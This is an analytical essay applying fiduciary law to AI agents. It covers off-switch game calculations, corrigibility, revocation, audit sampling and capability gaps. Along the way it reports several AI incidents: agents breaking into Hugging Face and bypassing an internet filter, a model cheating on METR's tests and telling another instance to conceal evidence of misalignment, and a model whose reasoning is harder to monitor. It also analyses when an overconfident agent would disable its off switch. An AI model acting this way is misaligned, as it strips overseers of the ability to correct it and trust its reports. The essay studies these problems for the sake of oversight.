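If the agent is instead 95% sure that the move is worth +10, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5$e$, so waiting is better only if the teacher errs less than about 9.5% of the time. If the agent is 99% sure, that limit falls to about 2%. A teacher who makes the wrong decision 20% of the time would therefore keep control over the agent that is 80% sure but lose it over the agent that is 95% sure, even though her judgment is no worse.

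The flat error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so that the human allows an action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-U/\beta)}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means a more error-prone human. With $\beta = 10$, the teacher would wrongly stop the good move about 27% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one about 12% of the time. Waiting would be worth about 5.4 to the agent that is 80% sure, which still beats 4. To the agent that is 95% sure it would be worth about 6.8, well short of 8.5.

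They also derive a general formula for an agent whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to what is actually good for her, and $C$ is the event that she overrides the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains from her judgement, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if her decisions were random.

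A designer could try to keep $\Delta$ positive by making the agent very unsure of itself. But such an agent would keep asking and get little done, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also points out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) addresses the opposite mistake, concluding that an agent with no uncertainty will disable its switch if the human is not fully rational.

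### A duty that doesn't depend on the sum

The calculation can fail even for a perfectly well-meaning agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on her own, which should not offer her an off switch. If the teacher's judgment is closer to the toddler's than she thinks, a duty to remain revocable might seem to require the agent to let her harm herself.

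The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the game treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as the same move. Outside the game, an agent can act without asking and leave the switch working. A trustee buys and sells shares all year without consulting anybody, and a court can still remove him. If the teacher is bad at judging bond funds and has authorised the agent to move the money without asking her, it has a reason to do so, but no comparable reason to stop her closing the account the next morning.

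The toddler example also supports giving the switch to someone else, such as a parent who can watch the car from home. Private law similarly lets a court, rather than the ward, remove a guardian. A holder's high error rate counts against having a switch at all only if nobody better is available to hold it.

The hardest case is when the agent is confident, the best available human makes mistakes, and the agent estimates that it would do better by ignoring her. That estimate may be wrong. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the bond fund is right, but the true probability is 80%, and the teacher errs a fifth of the time. The agent values waiting at 7.4 and acting at 8.5, so it acts. Waiting was actually worth 5.6 and acting 4, so the agent's overconfidence has left her 1.6 worse off. If the agent's 95% had been correct, a rule that made it wait would have left her 1.1 worse off.

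On these figures, the rule is worthwhile only if agents like this are overconfident more than about 41% of the time. That threshold is high enough that someone who considered only these figures might let a well-tested agent ignore her. But the figures cover a single decision. An agent that disables its switch to protect one investment also prevents anyone from correcting its later mistakes, including mistakes in estimating its own reliability. The agent can't safely use that estimate to judge whether it is overconfident, because the estimate itself is in doubt.

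Under agency law, the principal's right to revoke her agent's authority doesn't depend on any such calculation. She can dismiss the agent for a bad reason or for none. The agent may object, and may have to finish a payment already under way, but must then stop. A duty to remain revocable can therefore hold even where the calculation doesn't support it, as long as its defenders admit that it will sometimes leave people worse off. The justification for the duty is that the agent's own confidence shouldn't determine whether anyone can stop it, rather than that the human usually knows best.

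### Getting a superior agent to accept correction

An agent can have a duty and ignore it. Rost calls corrigibility the most important requirement for an AI system with public powers and also the most paradoxical, because a system far more capable than its overseers would be accepting constraints it could overcome. He considers four ways such a system might come to accept them.

The system might value accepting correction. Rost objects that this only restates the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what people want. The off-switch game seems to fall into this category, since its robot defers because it wants what is good for the human. The bond example shows how that motive can stop producing deference once the agent is more confident in its own judgment than in the human's. A superior system would presumably reach that point often.

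Engineers might build the system so that it can't get around its constraints, however capable it is. Rost says that researchers are working on this but nobody has demonstrated a solution for systems this capable.

The system might be unable to escape its constraints. Rost replies that this contradicts the assumption that the system is superior. His reply is a little hasty, because a system could be a much better economist than any human and still have no access to its own power supply. But people would want such a system to run things for them, and they would probably give it more access over time, as the council did with the pumps.

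Finally, the system might conclude that it should accept correction because people's trust helps it govern well. Rost doesn't reject this route, though he is unsure whether it differs from valuing correction from the start. It looks fragile, because a system that accepts correction only to keep people's trust has less reason to do so as people come to depend on the system and lose the option of withdrawing that trust.

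### Powers that run out

Rost's imagined arrangement for an AI system with limited public powers gives human institutions the right to suspend, replace or dissolve it, and requires them to reauthorise it periodically. With periodic reauthorisation, the system's power ends if nobody acts, so its supporters have to win a vote to keep it. Under an ordinary right to revoke, the power continues until opponents win a vote to end it.

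Rost's nearest precedent is the Roman dictator, an official given full authority in an emergency. The office lasted six months at most, and its holder had to preserve the constitution, not change it. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and could expect consequences if he didn't. It eventually failed when Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC and Julius Caesar later held it for life.

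An expiry date would also do little for the council with the broken link to its own pumps. In the tenth year it would have to renew the agent's mandate to keep supplying water, whether or not the agent deserved it. Periodic reauthorisation seems worth having only if the people voting could manage without the system long enough to replace it.

A government might try to avoid all this by giving an AI system its powers permanently, but some American precedent weighs against that. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1879), which Criddle and Fox-Decent quote, the US Supreme Court called the power of governing a trust, "no part of which can be granted away". It allowed Mississippi to ban a lottery company whose 25-year charter still had many years to run. The case was about the state's power to protect public health and morals, so it may not cover every function a government could give an AI system, but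 the reasoning fits a public fiduciary well. Officials who hold a power in trust for others should not give it to anyone from whom their successors could never recover it.

### The suspensions at OpenAI

Developers have already stopped capable agents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and moved to contain them (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). It then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

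On 20 September, an agent in another training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped the run. The company also said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer.

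Revocation worked in these cases, in the sense that OpenAI had the right to stop its systems and could do so with consequences it was willing to accept. This was probably partly because most of the systems it stopped were still in training, and few outsiders relied on them yet. Stopping an agent that was paying the bills of several million customers would have been much harder.

The developer, OpenAI, revoked the agents' authority each time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it, but neither Hugging Face, OpenAI's users nor the public had a way to shut down OpenAI's agents. OpenAI also kept the decision about when to resume training. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would do so only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

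Who the fiduciary is determines whether this meets the condition that someone other than the fiduciary can end the power. If the fiduciary is the AI agent, the condition was met, because the developer is someone else. If it is the developer, as Lange argues, then OpenAI was a fiduciary that restrained itself. That is commendable, but it leaves OpenAI's beneficiaries in the position of a ward whose guardian no one else can dismiss. A court or regulator with the right to order such a pause and the technical means to enforce it would meet the condition in either case.

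## Whether beneficiaries must be able to judge the performance

A right to stop an AI agent is of little use to people who can't tell when to use it. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* therefore says that fiduciary theory requires, besides revocability, that the beneficiary "retain capacity to assess performance". If this means the beneficiary in person, many ordinary fiduciary relationships don't meet the requirement.

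### Beneficiaries who cannot judge

Neither a two-year-old nor a man in a coma can judge whether a guardian has invested their money sensibly. Their guardians still have authority, because the law assigns that judgment to someone else. In England, someone appointed by the Court of Protection to manage another person's money usually reports each year to the Office of the Public Guardian, which can send a visitor or ask the court to remove the appointee. American guardians generally report to a court. If the retired teacher has dementia, an official who has never met her can still compare her bank statements with what her guardian claims to have spent.

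So fiduciary authority does not require that the beneficiary be able to judge the performance. It is harder to say whether fiduciary authority requires that someone be able to judge it, or whether this is only a sensible precaution.

Suppose a fire destroys a trustee's records through no fault of his, and for a year nobody can check what he did. He is still the trustee, and the sales he made that year still bind the trust. This suggests that assessment only shows whether a fiduciary is doing his duty, and that his authority depends on the duty, not on whether anyone can assess him.

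But a gap in the records differs from an arrangement that rules out assessment. A settlor who barred every beneficiary, official and court from ever examining the trustee's conduct would in effect have made the trustee a gift. The High Court of Justice's *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor* (2008) quotes a New Zealand judge who wrote that trustees' fundamental duty is to be accountable to all the beneficiaries. She said that setting up a trust creates obligations and matching rights, and that "otherwise there is no trust".

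The case for requiring that performance can be judged is stronger when the fiduciary holds public power. In Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory, examination by an independent body is part of what makes rule rightful. A public fiduciary can perhaps go a year without being examined, but not permanently.

An AI agent's work might become too difficult for anyone to assess, even if nobody intended that. A trustee whose records burned has to start new ones, and a court would replace him if he could never keep any. An agent whose work nobody can check should also be replaced, even if nobody is at fault.

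### Accounts without reasons

In practice, beneficiaries can use the duty to account to get figures much more easily than explanations. The leading English case concerns colliery shares that the seventh Marquess of Londonderry put in trust in 1934 for his descendants. The trustees could choose who got what. In the early 1960s, they decided how to divide the remaining capital among a class of 22 people, and the Marquess's daughter, Lady Helen Walsh, thought her share too small. The trustees gave her the accounts and the documents recording each distribution, but refused to show her the minutes of their meetings.

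In *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964), three Court of Appeal judges held that she had no right to the minutes unless she sued the trustees for bad faith. Trustees need not give reasons for a discretionary decision, and the minutes would have revealed them. The judges feared that explanations would embitter families and that few people would agree to be trustees if they had to defend every choice. Lord Justice Harman said that trustees who wanted privacy would otherwise have to "commit nothing to paper or destroy everything from meeting to meeting".

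If trustees volunteer a reason, a court can consider whether it is sound, so trustees have an incentive not to give one. A judge pointed out in 1851 that trustees would often be prudent to state only that they had met, considered the matter and come to a conclusion.

Later judges changed the basis of the rule more than its effect. In 1992, Michael Kirby, then a judge in New South Wales, wanted to abandon the rule as outdated paternalism, but his colleagues outvoted him. In *Schmidt v. Rosewood* (2003), the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from several Commonwealth countries, rejected the old idea that beneficiaries can see trust documents because they own them. Disclosure now depends on the court's power to supervise trusts, so a court may grant documents to someone with only a hope of benefiting and refuse them to someone with a secure interest. In *Breakspear*, Mr Justice Briggs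 held that trustees still need not explain themselves to beneficiaries of family trusts, although a court can override this confidentiality. He admitted that bad trustees might use it to hide their failings.

The Privy Council's *Ashley Dawson-Damer v Grampian Trust Company Ltd and another (The Bahamas)* (2025) shows how closely a court can examine a trustee's thinking once a claim reaches it. In 2006 and 2009, a trustee moved about 98% of a family fund, worth $402 million, into new trusts that excluded one beneficiary, a wealthy widow. The trustee had no current information about her finances and relied on advisers who were hostile to her. The judges found this a breach of duty, because a trustee can't weigh someone's needs without finding out what they are. They still let the transfers stand. The fund was meant mainly for the next generation and the trustee had kept back 2% in case she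 needed it, so she could not show that the trustee might have decided differently.

Judges in such cases ask whether the trustee considered the right things and, if it didn't, whether that matters enough to undo the decision. They don't ask whether they would have made the same choice. The widow learned about the transfers only in November 2013, and the final judgment came in July 2025, after a 21-day trial and two appeals. Courts also discourage people from suing just to search for grounds to sue, so a beneficiary may need some sign of a breach before she can see the papers that would prove it.

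Few of the arguments for withholding reasons apply to the savings agent. The teacher has no rival beneficiaries to quarrel with, and a paid developer doesn't need to be persuaded to take the job. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, suggests nearly the opposite rule, that the law could presume an agent disloyal until it explained how its actions served the user. The *Londonderry* rule makes more sense for an agent that divides a fund among several grandchildren, one of whom is seriously ill and doesn't know it. That agent could give its reasons to an auditor or a judge but not to the family.

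### Results, reasons and outside assessors

The teacher could judge her agent by its results or by its reasons, or she could pay an accountant to judge it for her.

Results are easy to observe, but they may take decades to tell her anything. Suppose the agent prefers funds that pay the developer a commission, which costs her 1% a year compared with a suitable index. Suppose also that luck moves each year's difference up or down by about 3 percentage points. Averaged over $T$ years, the effect of luck shrinks to about $3/\sqrt{T}$ points. By the usual standard of two standard errors, the loss stands out from luck only when

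$$1 = 2\times\frac{3}{\sqrt{T}}, \qquad\text{so } T = 36 \text{ years.}$$

A regulator comparing many customers' accounts would notice sooner, though perhaps not much sooner if the agent puts every customer in the same funds. An accountant who looked at how the agent chose the funds could find the commission in an afternoon.

Results are more useful for judging performance when nobody can examine the process. Rost describes COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a convicted person will reoffend. Its developer kept the method as a trade secret, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it as long as they received warnings about its limits. Outsiders could still compare the predictions with what people went on to do. Journalists found substantial racial disparities, and later research found that the program did no better than untrained volunteers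 with very little information. These comparisons were possible because the program made the same kind of prediction about thousands of people whose later behavior became known, so a decision to build one reservoir can't be checked in the same way.

If the teacher pays an accountant to check the agent's work, she has to judge the accountant instead of the bonds. That usually helps, because she can find out who pays him, whether he holds a licence and whether she can sue him without knowing how a bond works. It doesn't help if the accountant can't follow the agent's work either.

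### How legislators oversee a central bank

Rost's best example of overseeing experts is the central bank. Politicians hand over control of interest rates partly because they would otherwise be tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. The bank remains accountable to them because it publishes minutes and holds press conferences, its leaders must testify before the legislature, and politicians choose those leaders.

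Legislators can judge a central bank's performance without knowing how to set interest rates. With help from their own economists, they can see whether inflation met its target and whether the governor's explanation for a miss makes sense. Rost cites the former central banker Paul Tucker, who thinks such delegation is legitimate only if the mandate is clear and limited.

The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, now 2%, and the Office for National Statistics measures inflation, so the Bank neither chooses the standard nor measures its own performance. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank's governor has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why. Many economists in universities and commercial banks also know as much as the Bank's staff and readily point out its mistakes. Legislators can therefore listen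 to experts argue, which is much easier than working out the answer themselves.

Performance can still be hard to judge under this arrangement. When British inflation passed 11% in October 2022, anyone could see that the Bank of England had missed its target. It was much harder to tell how much of the miss came from higher gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine and how much from the Bank raising interest rates too late, because that depends on what would have happened under a different policy.

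### The track-record test

Rost draws a track-record test from Raz's service conception of authority. Under the test, people who can't follow an authority's reasoning may still have grounds to accept its decisions if they can see that those decisions leave them better off than they would otherwise have been. Rost considers this the most promising way for an AI system to acquire legitimate authority. He thinks it may work when the gap in ability is moderate, but sees two difficulties when the gap is very large.

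First, the agent changes the world against which people measure it. If it manages one teacher's savings, a bond index shows fairly well how she would have done otherwise. If it manages the savings of ten million people, its own purchases move the index, so it could look average in a market it had made worse for everyone. A government could preserve a comparison by introducing an agent in randomly chosen districts and leaving the others alone for a few years. This might work for school timetables, but hardly for a system that coordinates the whole country's electricity. People can also lose the comparison over time, as a council would if it forgot how to run its own pumps and so couldn't say what running them itself would cost.

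The second difficulty is that a capable agent can anticipate the measures and shape them, as people already do. When British hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, critics accused some of them of leaving patients in ambulances outside so that the clock didn't start. An AI agent told to shorten waiting lists might do something subtler, such as making the referral form slightly more tiresome to fill in. Someone would then have to notice that the length of the list no longer reflected whether people were getting treatment. Rost worries that if the gap is large enough, the agent may be the only one able to notice.

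Having someone other than the agent measure its performance, as Britain does with its inflation figures, should prevent the cruder tricks. The agent should not choose its benchmark, compute its score or write the customer satisfaction survey. This gives less protection against an agent that can predict what an independent statistician will count. Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can assess outcomes. That seems right and is roughly what Tucker asks of central banks, but it would rule out many of the problems people would most want the system's help with.

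### A hundred sampled tasks

A reviewer who examines the agent's work directly depends less on a single measure, but she has to recognise a breach when she sees one. Suppose an agent breaches its duty in 2% of its tasks, and a reviewer reads 100 tasks chosen at random. If $b$ is the share of tasks with a breach, $d$ the share of breaches that she recognises and $n$ the number of tasks she reads, the chance that she finds at least one breach is

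$$P = 1-(1-bd)^n$$

If she recognises 90% of breaches, the chance is $1-0.982^{100}$, or about 84%. If she recognises only 20%, it falls to $1-0.996^{100}$, or about 33%, even though the agent behaves identically.

A clean report from the weaker reviewer is therefore only weak evidence that the agent is faithful. Suppose the teacher thinks her agent is equally likely to be perfectly faithful or to breach its duty 2% of the time. If the better reviewer finds nothing, she can lower her estimate of the probability that the agent is unfaithful from 50% to about 14%, but only to about 40% if the weaker reviewer finds nothing.

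The weaker reviewer can compensate by reading more tasks, but only if she has some chance of recognising every kind of breach. She would need about 450 tasks to have the same chance of finding a breach as the better reviewer has with 100. If she always spots overcharging but never spots a subtly bad bond, and overcharging makes up a fifth of the breaches, the formula gives the same 33%. In that case she would miss every bad bond even if she read ten thousand tasks.

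False alarms make her position worse. If she also mistakes 2% of proper tasks for breaches, then in a sample of 100 she will on average recognise 0.4 breaches and raise about two false alarms. Only about one in six of her complaints would be justified, and the developer could reasonably stop taking them seriously. With the same rate of false alarms, nearly half of the better reviewer's complaints would be justified.

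All these figures assume that the agent doesn't know which tasks the reviewer will read. If it does, the breaches will presumably be elsewhere.

### What evaluators could tell in 2026

Professional evaluators, who know much more about the systems than ordinary users do, already have some of these problems. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time.

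Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to count these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
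|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR doesn't regard any of them as robust. METR also had few long tasks to test with. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied, METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

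This is a small example of Rost's second difficulty, since the model interfered with the measurement of its own ability. The cheating was fairly crude, and METR caught enough of it to see that it mattered, so the work was not too advanced for people to understand. The test also measured ability rather than loyalty, so it shows how hard it is to score a capable model but not whether Sol would serve a user faithfully.

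METR found some comfort in how obvious the bad behaviour was, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to hide misconduct, it would probably also catch something worse. METR said it might worry more if later models seemed better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

The next model, GPT-6 Astra, made that worry more concrete. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring these steps can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But when OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, the model card reported a "substantial decrease" in how well this worked, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to a passage from the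 system card in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) connects the problem to a design in which part of the reasoning is not in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues complained that the first press report had caused undue alarm, and said that OpenAI had placed limits on the design.

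OpenAI accepts in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It based this largely on tests where it told the model to evade them, so the result shows that Astra can hide its reasoning, not that it usually does. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

Astra may well be the more faithful of the two models, but it is difficult to confirm an improvement in behaviour when the means of observing it gets worse at the same time. The invented reviewer would recognise an average of 1.8 breaches per 100 tasks if the agent breached its duty 2% of the time and she recognised 90% of breaches. She would get the same average if it breached its duty 9% of the time and she recognised 20%. She can't tell these agents apart unless she can separately estimate what share of breaches she misses.

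### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators like METR are one substitute for the beneficiary's own judgement. METR had access that no customer has, to Sol's raw chain of thought and to a version without some of the usual safeguards. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says this review was meant to check only for confidential information and did not lead it to change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

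METR also says that tests before release can't establish whether training is merely teaching models to evade monitoring, because finding out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and can watch training and read internal incident reports. They could learn how often the monitors fail, which is the number missing from the reviewer's calculation.

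She would also depend more on the company than a visitor does. If she needs its permission to enter the building and its approval to publish, she has reasons to avoid offending it. Company auditors have long had this problem. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001, while also earning large consulting fees from it.

A law requiring audits could give an evaluator a right to enter, a right to publish, and an appointment that the developer can't end, none of which a contract with the developer can guarantee. She would then be more like the official who checks a guardian's accounts. But a law can't make her better at recognising breaches. If she misses four out of five, a legal duty to hire her would mostly produce clean reports, and the public might trust them more because the law required them.

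### AI systems that check other AI systems

Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring can cope with agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and in great numbers. An AI checker could at least keep up by reading every task instead of just 100, and it might recognise breaches that a human reviewer misses. Rost reports that weaker supervisors can partially oversee stronger models, and he thinks any workable plan for an AI system with public powers would need several systems that check one another.

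Suppose the weaker reviewer, who recognises 20% of breaches, gets help from an AI checker that recognises 60%. If their misses are independent, together they recognise 68%, and the chance of finding at least one breach in 100 tasks rises from 33% to about 75%. If the checker is a copy of the agent and hides its breaches, the chance stays at 33%, but the teacher will believe it is 75%.

There is some evidence for that danger. OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which Sol tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A checker from a rival developer would probably be safer, though developers train their models on much the same data, so two models may miss the same problems without colluding. Kolt asks whether a subagent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the human at the top. A checker, at least, should report to the human.

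Somebody then has to assess the checker. A second checker would need assessing too, but people can test a checker without being as capable as it is or having expertise in bonds. They can plant breaches among ordinary tasks and count how many it reports, since they already know where the planted breaches are. If it catches 30 of 50, its true detection rate for breaches of that kind is probably between about 46% and 72%. This is the separate estimate that the human reviewer lacked.

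The test works only for kinds of breach that people can think of and make convincing. For the savings agent, these include most of what the teacher has reason to fear, such as hidden commissions, trades she didn't authorise, and disclosure of her account details to strangers. An auditor could invent fifty examples of each. An agent with powers over a country's economy might harm people in ways that no auditor had imagined, and a checker's good score on planted breaches would be little evidence that it could catch those harms.

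## Whether a large capability gap defeats the model

An auditor can test a savings agent with planted breaches because she knows what disloyalty with money looks like. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost considers AI systems that nobody could test this way. He argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", or rough parity of mind, between those who govern and those they govern. A system far more capable than any person would break this assumption, and he thinks several basic requirements of good government would then fail. The paper is a conceptual preprint and reports no experiments.

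### What theories of government take for granted

Rost finds the assumption in theories that otherwise disagree. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if officials can justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, and citizens can't accept reasons they can't follow. Jürgen Habermas wanted law to come from discussion among free and equal citizens, and a superhuman system would not be one of them. Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise.

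People might be unable to follow a system's reasoning because it is opaque or because it is incomprehensible. Opaque reasoning is hidden, as when the developer of the COMPAS sentencing program kept its method secret, and better tools or disclosure could reveal it. Reasoning is incomprehensible if people could inspect every step and still not understand it. A 200-page judgment is difficult but still comprehensible to a patient reader, because the judge thinks much as the reader does. Rost expects a superhuman system's reasoning to be incomprehensible, since the system would lose its advantage if it had to reason only in ways humans can follow.

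That last step does not follow, because finding an answer can be much harder than checking it. A large computer might need months to find the two primes whose product is a given 200-digit number, but a person could confirm the answer by multiplying them with pencil and paper. A system required to justify its decisions in terms people understood would keep any advantage it had in finding good ones. How much this helps depends on the subject, since nobody has a comparably short way to check, for example, that a particular carbon tax is the best one for the next century.

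### Six tests and an imagined system

Rost imagines a system that is much more capable than any human institution across a broad range of the subjects governments deal with. It holds a public office above national and local governments. A constitution limits it to one domain, such as verifying that states keep a treaty, watching for threats to human survival, or getting states to cooperate when each would rather let the others contribute. Lower governments keep their authority over everything else, and people can suspend or dissolve the system. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job, so the failures he finds don't depend on the system being hostile.

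He puts this arrangement to six tests, after trying each one on an institution that people already have.

| Test | What it asks | Existing example | Rost's view of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does its authority have a basis that people can accept? | COMPAS in criminal sentencing | Needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see what it does, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Central banks | Contingent |
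| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | The Roman dictator | Contingent, but open to dispute |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control what it does? | The European Commission | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't handle? | National parliaments' objections to draft EU laws | Open to better design |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Open to better design |

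A contingent failure is one that technical progress could remove, for instance by making the system's reasoning easier to inspect. Better design might deal with the risk of depending on a single system, perhaps by using several. But Rost thinks no redesign would settle what it means to justify a decision to people who can't follow the reasons for it, or to control something that outperforms everyone who might contest its decisions. Those problems need theory that doesn't exist yet.

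Rost calls a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of the six tests, though he admits that existing institutions don't pass all of them perfectly. Critics of the European Commission, for example, say that voters have no effective way to contest its policies, yet few of them want to abolish it. A failed test is therefore a reason to compare the system with the human institutions it would replace or supervise, and the comparison might sometimes favour the system.

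### The most hospitable theory and the most undermined

Rost calls fiduciary theory the most hospitable framework for an AI system with public powers. It does not require people to have chosen the system, as consent theory does, or the system to take part in their debates. But he also calls it the framework that a radical capability gap undermines most, because he thinks it requires people to be able to revoke the system's authority and assess its performance, and the gap threatens both abilities.

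This is hard to reconcile with his own table. Revoking an arrangement falls under corrigibility and assessing it falls under accountability, and Rost thinks technical progress might rescue both. He thinks public reason and non-domination need new theory, so Rawls's and Pettit's accounts appear to face a more serious problem than Fox-Decent's. Rost does warn that the word "contingent" may understate the damage to accountability. Perhaps he means that the reversal is greatest for fiduciary theory, because the system comes closest to qualifying under it but is still ruled out.

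Fiduciary law also doesn't require the fiduciary and beneficiary to be as close in ability as Rost supposes, since a court can assess and dismiss a guardian on the ward's behalf. Guardianship of a two-year-old works because the guardian and the judge have comparable minds, even though the guardian and the child do not. A capability gap therefore threatens the model only when it is between the system and its most capable overseer, however far behind the beneficiary may be.

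### Whether the result is built in

Someone could object that the argument is circular, because the tests come from democratic and republican theory, which value understanding and control, and Rost applies them to something that by definition exceeds human understanding. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results on these tests, whereas rigged tests would have failed them all. Central banks largely pass the accountability test, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. He also asks of each failure whether it shows a fault in the imagined system or a limit of the theory behind the test.

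The mixed results show that the tests aren't biased against institutions in general, but people could still evaluate every institution in that trial. Rost calls a capability gap bounded if the overseer can still evaluate the work independently, and radical if the overseer can no longer do this well enough to keep the usual safeguards working. Safeguards that need independent evaluation therefore fail across a radical gap by definition, and no system that far ahead of its overseer could have passed the tests.

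So the charge of circularity partly succeeds. It is close to a truism that a radical gap defeats oversight, and we still need to know whether the gap is radical for a particular system doing a particular job. We can't tell this from the difference in ability. A computer is far better than a schoolchild at finding prime factors, but the gap is bounded because she can check its answers. A builder of ordinary intelligence may be impossible to check once he has poured concrete over his mistakes. The same AI system might be easy to oversee when it draws up hospital rotas and impossible to oversee when it plans an economy.

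### Checks that fail together

Rost's claim about how safeguards fail depends less on his definitions. Human institutions can survive one weak check because others make up for it. A central bank may say little about its reasoning, but legislators can still question the governor and refuse to reappoint her. Rost argues that a radical capability gap removes this protection. Overseers need to understand the system's reasons, evaluate its performance and contest its decisions. He thinks these are all forms of one ability, so overseers would lose all three together.

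Suppose a court, a legislative committee and an auditor could each stop a system from doing serious harm, and each misses 20% of the harmful decisions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of those decisions. If they all rely on the same ability to evaluate the system and so miss the same decisions, the figure is 20%.

Most real arrangements would fall somewhere between. Let $q$ be the share of harmful decisions that nobody can evaluate, and $r$ the chance that any one body misses one of the others. Each body still misses 20% overall, so

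$$q+(1-q)\,r = 0.2$$

and the chance that all three miss a harmful decision is

$$P = q+(1-q)\,r^3$$

| Share of harmful decisions that nobody can evaluate | Chance that all three bodies miss one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% |

Even a small shared blind spot accounts for nearly all the risk. Adding a fourth body of the same quality would cut the chance that every body misses a harmful decision from 0.8% to 0.16% if their mistakes were independent, but only from 10.1% to 10.0% if one harmful decision in ten was too hard for any of them to detect. In the second case, a government should spend its money on finding a way to evaluate those decisions rather than on another body.

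The calculation is also favorable to the overseers because it keeps each body's failure rate at 20%, and a wider capability gap would presumably raise that rate. If each body failed 60% of the time, all three would miss the same decision about 22% of the time, even if their mistakes were independent.

But overseers can fail together even without facing a superhuman system. Rost says that the checks on governments have stayed independent because the assumptions behind them have always held, but he also describes the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as a correlated failure of institutions. Many supervisors, bank boards and rating agencies had relied on similar assumptions about house prices. Afterwards, people could work out what had gone wrong and change some of the rules, though Rost notes that the reforms were modest. They might not even be able to diagnose a failure that came from a system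 they couldn't understand.

### The kindly master

People might object to such a system even if it never did any harm. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, revives the Roman view that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because he does what he likes only as long as the master lets him. Pettit compares this to a row of open doors with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. Rost concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superhuman governor would dominate people who had no effective control over it. With human institutions, the remedy is to replace the officials or narrow their powers. Rost thinks this remedy doesn't apply when the domination comes from the capability gap itself.

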